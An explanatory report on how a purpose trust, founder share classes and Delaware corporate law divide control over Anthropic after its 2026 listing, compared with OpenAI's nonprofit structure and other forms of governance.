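# Trusts and nonprofits that control AI companies, compared with other forms of governance

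## What does it mean to control a company without owning it?

In most companies, the shareholders who put up the money also elect the board of directors, which hires the chief executive. Anyone who buys more than half of the votes can usually replace the directors. Some AI companies work differently. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust with no stake in the profits elects most of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints and removes the directors of the company that runs the business. Investors have put large sums into both companies without getting the usual control over the board.

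Control rights are powers over how a company is run, above all the power to elect and remove its directors. Economic rights are claims on its money, such as dividends (payments to shareholders out of profit) and the proceeds of a sale. An ordinary share carries both, which is why people don't usually distinguish them when they talk about "owning" a company, but company law lets founders separate them.

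Control without ownership became a practical matter for many more people in November 2026, when Anthropic closed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who gets to say no at such a company when commercial pressure conflicts with its stated mission.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

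Most large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a company's board manages it or directs the people who do. The board acts by majority vote of the directors present, provided enough of them attend. Shareholders elect the board and vote on some major transactions, but they have no right to run the business from day to day. The law textbook Open Casebook makes this last point against the popular view that shareholders are the bosses.

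Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. A shareholder who dislikes the company's strategy cannot order the chief executive to change it, but can help elect directors who will. The board can in turn fire executives, and both directors and executives know they can be removed.

Directors also owe legal duties. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the best interests of the corporation and its shareholders, and forbids them to use their seats for personal gain. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and courts intervene only for gross negligence. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no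 conflicting interest and act carefully and in good faith.

That leaves directors a lot of discretion. A board that delayed a product for six months of safety testing could argue that accidents are bad for business, and a court would probably not intervene. Directors have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis believes they would have breached their duties by rejecting his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

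Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour customers or the public in less dramatic cases. When Anthropic announced its trust, it argued that every mechanism that holds directors to account pushes them toward shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. This argument is persuasive, and it would hold even if the formal duty turned out to be quite loose.

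### How one share can control a board

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is its founding legal document. Each share carries one vote by default, but the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions allow the charter to create several classes of shares, with full, limited or no voting rights and different claims on the company's money.

Technology founders have used this freedom for years. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives the examples of Facebook and Google, whose founders got shares with ten votes each while the public got shares with one vote or none. At ten votes to one, a founder with 10% of the shares outvotes everybody else combined. Selling more one-vote shares would gradually reduce that majority, but the company can avoid this by selling non-voting shares instead. In *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that insiders who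 add a non-voting class can keep control whatever their economic stake.

A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Suppose a company has seven directors and 1,000 ordinary shares, all held by investors. An outside body holds one special share. The charter lets the holder of that share elect four of the directors but gives it no other rights, so it receives no dividends or proceeds from a sale of the company and has no vote on general matters. The ordinary shareholders elect the other three directors.

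Now let one investor buy 600 of the ordinary shares. If the board pays a dividend of $10 million, each ordinary share receives $10,000 and this investor collects $6 million. If a rival buys the whole company for $500 million, the investor collects $300 million. The outside body gets nothing either time. Yet the investor's 600 votes can fill three seats at most, and buying the remaining 400 shares would not add a fourth. Here is what happens when the outside body's four directors want one thing and the ordinary shareholders want another:

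| Decision | Who has to agree | Result of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or firing the chief executive | A majority of the board | The four directors get their way |
| Holding back a risky product | A majority of the board, if the matter reaches it | The four directors get their way |
| Paying a dividend | A majority of the board | The four directors get their way, though all the money would go to ordinary shareholders |
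| Selling the whole company | The board and the ordinary shareholders | No sale |
| Abolishing the special share | The board, the ordinary shareholders and the outside body | The special share survives |

The bottom row follows from the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* provisions. The board has to propose a change to the charter before shareholders can vote on it, and any class whose rights the change would harm gets a separate vote. The outside body's four directors can therefore decline to propose the change, and the body itself can vote against it. A drafter can weaken this protection in advance, because Delaware law lets the powers of a share depend on outside events, including other people's decisions. The charter could provide that the special share loses its votes if holders of 85% of the ordinary shares agree. Anyone reading a real charter of this kind should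 look for such a clause early.

Selling new shares does not reduce the outside body's control. If the company sells another 1,000 ordinary shares, the big investor's stake falls from 60% to 30%, but the outside body still elects four of the seven directors. This makes the arrangement very attractive to a business that has to raise funds repeatedly.

Still, this kind of control is limited. The outside body picks the four directors but cannot tell them how to vote. If one of them sides with the ordinary shareholders' three directors, the outside body loses its majority until it replaces that director. It can do that alone, because only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. Four directors are enough for a valid meeting, so if two of the outside body's four stay away, the ordinary shareholders' three can outvote the remaining two.

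The law also limits this kind of control. In an ordinary corporation, all seven directors owe the same duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whoever chose them. If four directors refused a generous takeover offer for the sake of the public, they could face the problem that Gadinis described at Twitter. Changing who picks the directors therefore does little for the public unless the directors' duties also change.

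Anthropic's share structure is more complicated than the invented one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells stock to the public, describes two classes of shares that have no economic rights. The trust holds one, which elects most of the directors, and the co-founders' company holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Another class, held mostly by business partners, has economic rights but almost no votes.

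### Public benefit corporations, purpose trusts and charities

A company usually changes its directors' duties by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. Practical Law (2020) gives employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples of those people. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered more than the sale price.

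Balancing is therefore required, but the duty is weak. Directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. They owe no duty to the members of the public whom the stated benefit concerns, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on its progress, measured against standards the board chooses. It does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

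PBC status does not change who elects the board. The rest of Delaware's corporate law still applies, so shareholders of a PBC with only ordinary shares can remove directors for giving too much weight to the public interest, even though the directors are required to consider it. The publicly traded PBCs that Ortutay lists, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, so there is little experience with PBCs of that size. Anthropic considered PBC status insufficient. It says the status legally allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, and that it set up its trust to give them an incentive to do so.

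A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. In the familiar kind, they use it for named beneficiaries, such as a family's children, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees of a purpose trust pursue a purpose instead. They helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but are hardly neutral about its merits. The property can be a single share, in which case the trustees' main job is to vote it in line with the purpose. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, someone else needs the right to do so, and that person can be named in its founding document.

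A charitable nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn income and even own a business, but it cannot pay out profits to insiders, and its board must devote its assets to its charitable mission. In return, it is usually exempt from tax. OpenAI began in this form. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes its 2016 application for tax exemption, which gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. A charity's directors don't have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns, as a PBC's directors do. So when a charity controls a PBC, the controlling board has a stricter duty than the board it controls.

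### Why founders would give control away

Founders who set up these structures worry that investors will press for speed and revenue even though the technology could do widespread harm. Anthropic describes this as a problem of externalities, the effects of a deal on people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public cannot. A factory's neighbours breathe its smoke without having agreed to anything, and Anthropic expects the externalities of AI to be much larger, from national security risks to economic upheaval. Laws address much ordinary pollution, but Morley and colleagues report that the founders believe comparable laws and norms do not yet constrain AI companies. On that view, some of the restraint has to come from the company's own governance.

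Anthropic also maintains that safety and revenue usually don't conflict, because safety research requires frontier models, which require revenue to build. The structure is for the rare decisions where they do conflict, such as whether to test a model for catastrophic risks or ship it before a competitor does.

An obvious objection is that these companies need investors' money too much to disappoint them at those moments. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to a filing that Lévesque cites. Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three end up putting financial interest first in such conflicts, however they arrange their boards. If that is right, the legal differences between them matter much less than their founders hope. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the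 real test will come if public benefit becomes costly.

### Five arrangements and three tests

AI companies have tried several answers to the question of who should hold the controlling votes:

- A purpose trust elects most of the board, as at Anthropic.
- A nonprofit parent appoints the board, as at OpenAI. Foundation-owned companies such as Novo Nordisk and Bosch are older relatives of this arrangement.
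- Founders keep control through shares with extra votes, as at Facebook's owner, Meta.
- A parent company owns the AI developer outright, as Alphabet owns Google DeepMind.
- The company is a PBC and has no special controller, so shareholders elect the board in the usual way.

These can overlap. Anthropic is a PBC with a purpose trust, and its founders hold a majority of the general vote besides.

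Three tests are useful for comparing forms of governance. Independence means that the overseers are free from the influence of people who have money or jobs at stake in the company. Anthropic argues that its trustees are independent because they hold no equity and take no share of the profits. Overseers who formally meet this test may still owe their positions to the company's founders or belong to the same social circles, so it also matters who appointed them. Capital access means that the company can raise funds on reasonable terms. Accountability means that somebody can demand answers from the overseers or replace them.

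An arrangement that does better on one test tends to do worse on another. The outside body with the special share earns nothing from the company, so one might trust it to turn down a profitable but dangerous plan. But it also loses nothing if it is lazy or wrong, and the investors who do lose cannot vote it out. Letting those investors remove it would fix that, but it would then depend on the people it was meant to resist. Letting its members choose their own successors keeps investors out of the selection, but leaves a small group answering mainly to itself.

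Investors can see all this before they buy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status alone might lead some of them to pay less for the stock. A company that needs their money may reassure them with board seats or a way to override the outside body, and each such concession reduces independence. But the tests do not always conflict. Selling shares to the public brings in capital and also forces a company to disclose more, and Gadinis thinks the questions investors ask of a listed company could do as much for transparency as anything in Anthropic's charter. However, investors ask about what matters to them, and people who own no shares still have no vote.

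## How does the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board work?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust that holds one special share in the company, the Class T share. The share lets the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it pays them nothing and gives them no vote on the other matters that shareholders decide. Anthropic phased in the trust's power starting in 2023. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it issued another special share, the Class F share, which gives its seven co-founders a narrow majority of the general shareholder vote.

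### The 2023 design

Anthropic planned something like the trust as early as 2021. The documents for its Series A, its first large funding round, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic reworked the legal structure, had outside lawyers and academics look for ways it might fail, and searched for trustees. When its Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock and issued all of it to the trust.

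The trust's power to elect directors was designed to grow in stages. According to Morley and colleagues, the board had five seats at the time, and the trustees would elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three. Each increase would come after a set period or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years in any case.

If the trust has elected one of five directors, that director can ask questions and hear the answers, but the other four can outvote them. Two directors need one ally to win a vote. Three can win by themselves, but only if they all agree.

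Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes. It also believed that a young company works best when few parties share in governing it, and that checks become more important as its effects on outsiders grow. A side benefit of tying the phase-in to fundraising was that the trust would gain seats as investors put in more money and had more reason to press for returns. The drawback was that the founders and investors could outvote the trust's directors in the early years, even on risky decisions.

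In 2023, Anthropic also created a board seat for a director elected by Series C and later investors, to give those investors their own voice.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, on a board that has grown to seven. That is 57% of the seats, which is less than the planned 60% but still a majority, and the trust gained this right well within the four years. In September Anthropic combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one without changing the trustees' powers. The single share no longer carries the very small claim on the company's money that the original shares did.

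### The trustees

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic wanted people with no financial interest in the company and with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Its board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their successors since then. Morley and colleagues compare them to the directors of a nonprofit hospital, who also elect their successors.

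Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the other trustees must decide every year whether to keep that person. Zinner says trustees can renew their terms without limit, so a trustee can stay for decades if the others approve. Nobody outside the trust votes on renewals.

Anthropic can advise on the choice of new trustees but doesn't make it. Under the 2023 terms, trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments and consider their views. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, which Anthropic gave investors in November 2026, the board's Nominating and Governance Committee also gets advance notice. The trustees then decide by majority vote. One of the five places was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus, so three of the four trustees could have chosen the next one.

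A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee. Its role is to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law, and it has no part in choosing directors.

The trust's legal purpose is broader than safety, though people sometimes describe it as a safety board. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances profit, the public's interests and its mission, much as the directors of any public benefit corporation must. A trustee who wanted Anthropic to stop selling AI altogether would have trouble reconciling that with the trust's purpose, because the trustees must also weigh shareholders' returns.

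Of the four trustees in office in October 2026, one ran a global health charity and another a national security think tank. The others were Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security. None is an AI safety researcher by profession, whereas the first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this. They don't need a technical background to choose capable directors, but they might need one to judge whether those directors have taken a technical risk seriously.

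### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's Class A shares, the only ones the public can buy, went on sale in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that they would trade on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT" from 19 November. The company was to issue the Class F share to the Founder LLC, through which the seven co-founders hold it, immediately before the offering closed on 20 November. The table combines the share class definitions in Anthropic's registration statement with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

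| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors; each co-founder also has about 240 million | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote for the whole class | Full |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |
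| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including on every director the trust does not elect | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The share classes that hold most of the financial value hardly overlap with the classes that carry control. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google's at 13.4%, before extra shares sold by the underwriting banks slightly diluted both. Together they own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them no say in who sits on its board.

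When a holder of Class N shares sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A and gain votes. This doesn't weaken the founders' control, because the Class A shares together still have 49.9% of the general vote and the Class F share still has 50.1%. If there were 10 billion Class A shares and business partners sold 2 billion Class N shares that then converted, each Class A share would count for a sixth less than before.

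The size of a co-founder's shareholding barely affects their say over the Class F vote. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave each with about 48 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg calculates that a co-founder could give away 98% and keep the same say.

Unlike the other classes, Class E exists only to give employees a vote on particular questions, one of which concerns the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can object to the trust's choice for one of its four seats, the "designated" seat, and leave the decision to an employee vote.

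### Who fills the seven seats

Before the listing, three groups elected Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examines the charter then in force. Ordinary shareholders elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trust elected four.

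The trust kept its four board seats after the listing, and shareholders now fill the other three by general vote. Investors therefore lost the right, held since the Series C round, to elect one director on their own. Those who own Class A shares can vote on the three seats, but they will normally lose if the co-founders disagree with them.

Suppose every Class A holder, from pension funds to people with ten shares, votes for the same challenger. The challenger gets 49.9% of the vote. The Founder LLC votes its one share for the sitting director, who keeps the seat with 50.1%. The registration statement warns buyers that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the outcome.

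The co-founders decide how to cast the Class F votes only if at least four of the Founder LLC's seven members agree. Otherwise, the votes follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over two candidates and Class A holders prefer the first by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes add about 30 percentage points to the first candidate's 30 and about 20 to the second's 20. The first candidate wins by 60% to 40%, the same result as if the Class F share did not exist. The founders still have some influence as ordinary shareholders, because their own Class A shares count in that vote.

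The trust has the right to fill four seats, but in late October 2026 one of them was empty. The trust had elected three of the six directors in office, and the other three were the Amodeis and Razavi. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So as long as the seat stayed empty, the three directors the trust had elected could lose to the other three, even if they all voted together. The trustees had the power to fix this by filling the seat, and loops urged them to do so.

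### Why the two powers don't add up

It's tempting to compare the trust's 57% of the board with the founders' 50.1% of the vote, or to combine them into some total. The sum would be 107%, which already suggests that something is wrong. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against treating the two as percentages of one vote. They belong to separate ballots:

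| Ballot | Trust | Founder LLC | All Class A holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the trust's four seats | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each of the other three seats | 0% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| A general shareholder resolution | 0% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

The trust's row is slightly too simple, because employees may get a vote on the designated seat. Otherwise, whoever holds a majority in a vote decides the whole result. The founders' majority in the general vote doesn't help them fill the trust's seats, so they could hold 90% of the general vote and still not elect a fourth director. Equally, the trustees cannot use their board majority to help pass a shareholder resolution, because the Class T share carries no votes on those resolutions.

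The trust and the co-founders could each still block a sale of the whole company, because a sale needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. The trust's four directors could vote against it on the board, and the co-founders could use their shareholder votes to reject a sale that the board had approved.

Most decisions, however, need only a majority of the board, not a shareholder vote. This formally favours the trust, since its four directors could dismiss the chief executive over the objections of the other three. But the founders have practical advantages that aren't in the table. They run the company, they know far more about its technology than a part-time director can, and two of them sit on the board they report to. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts, and says they can overrule the trust if employees side with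 them.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, and the trustees' other rights mostly help them use that power well. The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Examples that loops found in October 2026 include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. If Anthropic were about to transfer its best model to another company, the trustees would know beforehand and could talk to the directors they had elected, or replace them.

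Notice gives the trustees time to react but not a veto, a difference that press accounts have sometimes blurred. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article that came out four days before Anthropic's filing, says the trust can block important decisions. This is true in that four directors can block almost anything a board votes on, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the trustees themselves can turn down a product or a contract. Popular AI reports that the registration statement expressly denies the trust and its trustees any authority over daily management or setting strategy.

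An agreement that Morley and colleagues describe also entitles the trustees to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the trust's benefit. Trustees who know what to ask for should therefore be able to learn a lot, but because they work outside the company, they may not know when there is something to ask about.

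Finally, the trustees can give advice, either to the board or in public. The *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic's assessment of its own progress toward its mission, ends with a commentary from the trust (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic intends to publish such a report every year, which would give the trustees a regular opportunity to criticise the company, although in a document that the company publishes.

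Outsiders could not easily check some of the terms before the listing. In early October 2026, loops noted that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which contains the trust's internal rules, or a "Voting Agreement" that the trust appeared to be a party to. Such a contract, loops pointed out, might oblige the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. The prospectus has since disclosed that one of the trust's four board seats needs extra approval, an important limit that Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not mention.

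### A risky model, step by step

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a newly trained model can sometimes help an attacker break into the control systems of power stations, and they disagree about how much skill the attacker would need. A competitor will probably release a similar model within weeks. Should Anthropic release its model now or spend three more months on safeguards?

Executives and staff decide how to build Claude and whether to release or delay it. The trustees don't make this decision, and at first the board doesn't either. The trust has nothing to do if executives and staff choose to delay. If they choose to release, somebody has to bring the matter to the directors, most likely through the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, names the committee's members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive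 of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills.

The trustees might not know about any of this yet. A product launch is different from the transfer of a model to another owner, so the notice that loops describes might not cover it. They could hear about the test results from a director, or ask the company for them. If they were worried, they could tell the directors and the chief executive, but the executives could lawfully proceed anyway.

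If all four of the trust's seats are filled and all four directors want to wait, the board votes four to three against releasing the model yet, and the executives have to delay. The directors' duties allow this, because directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people the model might harm, but those duties also allow them to vote for release. If the executives convince one of the four, the board votes four to three for release, and the trustees can't order that director to change the vote.

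With a seat empty, as in October 2026, the trust is worse off because the vote is tied, with three directors for waiting and three for release. If the listed company has kept the old tie-breaking rule, the decision goes to Dario Amodei, the executive whose plan the board is reviewing.

The trustees' remaining option is to change the board. They can remove a director who voted for release and elect someone who takes the risk more seriously. That means finding a candidate who is willing to serve and, if the director holds the designated seat, getting past the nominating committee or the employees. The new board could then order the company to withdraw the model and could also dismiss the chief executive. By then, customers might have been using the model for a month, which is much longer than an attacker needs.

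The trust is poorly suited to stopping a particular release at short notice, but it can do more by influencing what people expect. An executive who knows that four directors take safety testing seriously may not propose a hasty release, and those directors know that the trustees can replace them. Anthropic's 2023 case for the trust rested on incentives of this kind, and the company did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. The incentives are only as strong as people's belief that the trustees would remove someone, and leaving one of the trust's seats empty for months doesn't encourage that belief.

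### A "controlled company" on Nasdaq

Nasdaq defines a controlled company as one in which a single person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Anthropic's registration statement says that Anthropic is a controlled company. KSL attributes this status to the trust's power over the board. This makes sense, because the 50.1% majority that the founders have through the Class F share covers only three of the seven seats.

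Most companies on Nasdaq must have a board with a majority of independent directors, meaning people who don't work for the company or have close ties to its management. Independent directors must also choose board candidates and set top executives' pay. A controlled company is exempt from these requirements but still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its Nominating and Governance Committee, which would otherwise have to consist of independent directors. Amodei is the company's president, chairs its board and belongs to the Founder LLC.

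The exemption was written for companies controlled by an owner, usually a family or a parent company, that has most of the stock and expects to pick the board. Making independent directors pick it seems pointless at such companies. At Anthropic, by contrast, the controller is a group of outsiders with no financial stake, whose purpose is to keep some distance between the board and the people who profit from the company. Their control allows an executive to join a committee normally limited to independent directors.

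The same committee also deals with the trust. The trustees must notify it before they appoint a new trustee, and it can object to their choice for the designated board seat. Daniela Amodei therefore has a vote on whether to object to one of the directors the trust elects to oversee her.

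## Who can overrule, change or abolish Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's shareholders can change or abolish the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' agreement, but only with a very large majority, reportedly 85%. If that means 85% of all general votes, the seven co-founders can block any attempt, because their Class F share carries 50.1% of those votes. The founders cannot abolish the trust by themselves. Employees can settle a dispute over one of the trust's four board seats. Without that seat, the trust would have only three of the seven directors.

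### The 2023 override

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one without asking the shareholders. A supermajority of shareholders, well above half, could change the trust even if every trustee objected.

It makes sense that the second route was temporary, because the directors' consent is a check on the trustees only while somebody else picks most of the directors. Once the trustees pick the majority, they could choose directors who would approve any change they wanted.

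Morley and colleagues call the shareholder vote a kind of failsafe. The trustees choose their own successors, and nobody can know who they will be in thirty years. Without the shareholder vote, investors could not vote out trustees who neglected the job or used their board majority to pursue a cause of their own. Fried, a critic of OpenAI's structure, similarly says in Fortune (2026) that people who design a body like the nonprofit that controls OpenAI should "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as its present members.

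The required majority was meant to grow over time because, according to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic would gain experience with the trust and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. Investors therefore had their best chance of undoing the trust in its early years, when it elected few directors and could do little that they would object to. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki, a reference site, used an AI model to check the threshold against a source document. The check found a figure of 85% of voting power, which applied from one year after the final stage of the trust's phase-in.

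### Why the trust agreement matters more than the charter

The version of Anthropic's charter in force in early October 2026 contained nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust, according to loops, who examined it. The charter did contain a procedure for converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock, which would end the stock's power to elect directors. But conversion required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares, so the trustees could refuse even if every other shareholder voted for it.

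This is compatible with what Anthropic and its lawyers had said since 2023, although it seems to contradict it. The charter gives the Class T share its powers. The trust agreement, a separate document, determines who votes that share and who can change the rules for choosing those people. As loops concluded, any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

If a large enough majority of shareholders amended the trust agreement so that shareholders choose the trustees, the new trustees could elect different directors, or give the consent that the charter requires and convert the share. The charter would not prevent this, because the shareholders would control the party it protects. Someone who read only the charter would therefore think the trust was much more secure than it is.

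TechCrunch reported on the terms the day after Anthropic filed its registration statement. According to 凤凰网's summary, the trust continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. The percentage matches Longterm Wiki's, but it may apply to different votes. "Voting power" would naturally include the founders' Class F share, which didn't exist in March 2026, while "ordinary shareholders" suggests a vote that excludes it. The definition in the trust agreement determines which reading is correct, and the two readings give the founders very different amounts of power.

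The trustees could also give up their own powers if the board approved, and they elect a majority of the board. The 85% threshold protects the trust against shareholders, but not against trustees who have lost interest or given in to pressure.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. According to KSL, the filing describes the aim as preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no obligation to Anthropic's mission came to hold the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But that duty is weak, and different people would be enforcing it through board elections.

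### What an 85% vote would take

If the threshold is 85% of all general votes, the founders can keep the trust even if every Class A holder opposes it. The Founder LLC casts 50.1% of those votes, which leaves the Class A holders with 49.9%, well short of the threshold.

To abolish the trust, the founders would need 34.9 percentage points of the vote in addition to their own 50.1%. Those points have to come from the Class A holders, who have 49.9, so about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 / 49.9) must support abolition.

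If the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders, so abolition would need 85% of Class A.

| Position of the Founder LLC | Share of Class A votes needed to abolish the trust |
|---|---|
| A majority of its members want to keep the trust | No share is enough |
| A majority of its members want to abolish it | About 70% |
| No majority either way | 85% |

Abstentions could make abolition harder still, because many small shareholders never vote. If the threshold is a percentage of all existing votes rather than votes cast, every unused vote has the same effect as a vote against abolition. If holders of a fifth of the Class A votes didn't vote, for example, abolition would need about 87% of the Class A votes cast, even with the founders' support.

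The founders can therefore protect the trust on their own, but they would need a lot of support to remove it. The trust is most at risk when the founders and investors both oppose it. If its directors delay a lucrative model and the founders agree with the delay, angry investors can't do much. If its directors dismiss Dario Amodei, however, the founders and investors may both want to remove the trust. Getting 70% of the Class A votes would be difficult but possible, especially if fund managers believed the dismissal had damaged the company.

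Investors would still have a reason to hesitate before helping to abolish the trust. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share carries a vote on every director the trust doesn't pick. If that rule stayed in place after the trust was gone, the founders would control the election of all seven directors. Abolishing the trust might rid investors of directors they disliked, but it would give them no more say over the replacements.

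If the threshold is instead 85% of the Class A shares alone, the Class F share no longer counts, and anyone with slightly more than 15% of Class A can save the trust. The seven founders' own Class A shares, about 240 million each and roughly 1.7 billion in total, would then matter a great deal.

Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, since its Public Benefit Fund has 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. By Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google have another 28% between them, also in Class N. That leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares, of which the founders would own around 15%, about the share needed to block abolition of the trust. If they gave away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged, all in Class A shares, they would be left with about 3% of the class. To save the trust, they would then need the charities that received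 the shares, or other shareholders, to vote with them.

If the founders give away their fortunes, each gift makes the trust easier to abolish under one definition but no less secure under the other.

### The employee vote on one seat

According to Anthropic's registration statement, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. One of the exceptions concerns the "designated" seat among the trust's four. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or the removal of the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct. Employees, who hold Class E shares for such purposes, then decide by vote. The co-founders have no Class E shares, but one of them, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee.

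The trust can elect only four of the seven directors, so it loses a vote if one of them sides with the other three. For example, if the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, three of their directors might agree while the designated director sided with the three whom the founders elected. The board would then vote four to three to keep Amodei. The trustees could try to replace the designated director, but if the committee refused and the employees voted to keep the director, Amodei would stay in office.

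Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. That is right about a dispute like the one above, but the founders cannot use the employee vote whenever they like. According to 凤凰网, the vote takes place only after the trust has tried to appoint or remove the designated director and the committee has objected. If the designated director already agrees with the trustees, the trust has its four votes and nothing triggers an employee vote.

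The committee might not object, either. Daniela Amodei is only one member, and boards normally choose committee members by majority vote. If the trust's four directors acted early and the charter allowed it, they could fill most of the committee with people who would support the trustees. This would be much harder during a dispute, when the designated director might already have changed sides.

A refusal can help the founders even if nobody wins the employee vote quickly, because the board can split three to three while the designated seat is empty. Dario Amodei would break the tie if Anthropic kept its old rule after the listing. He would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own job, but not in votes on ordinary questions, such as when to release a model.

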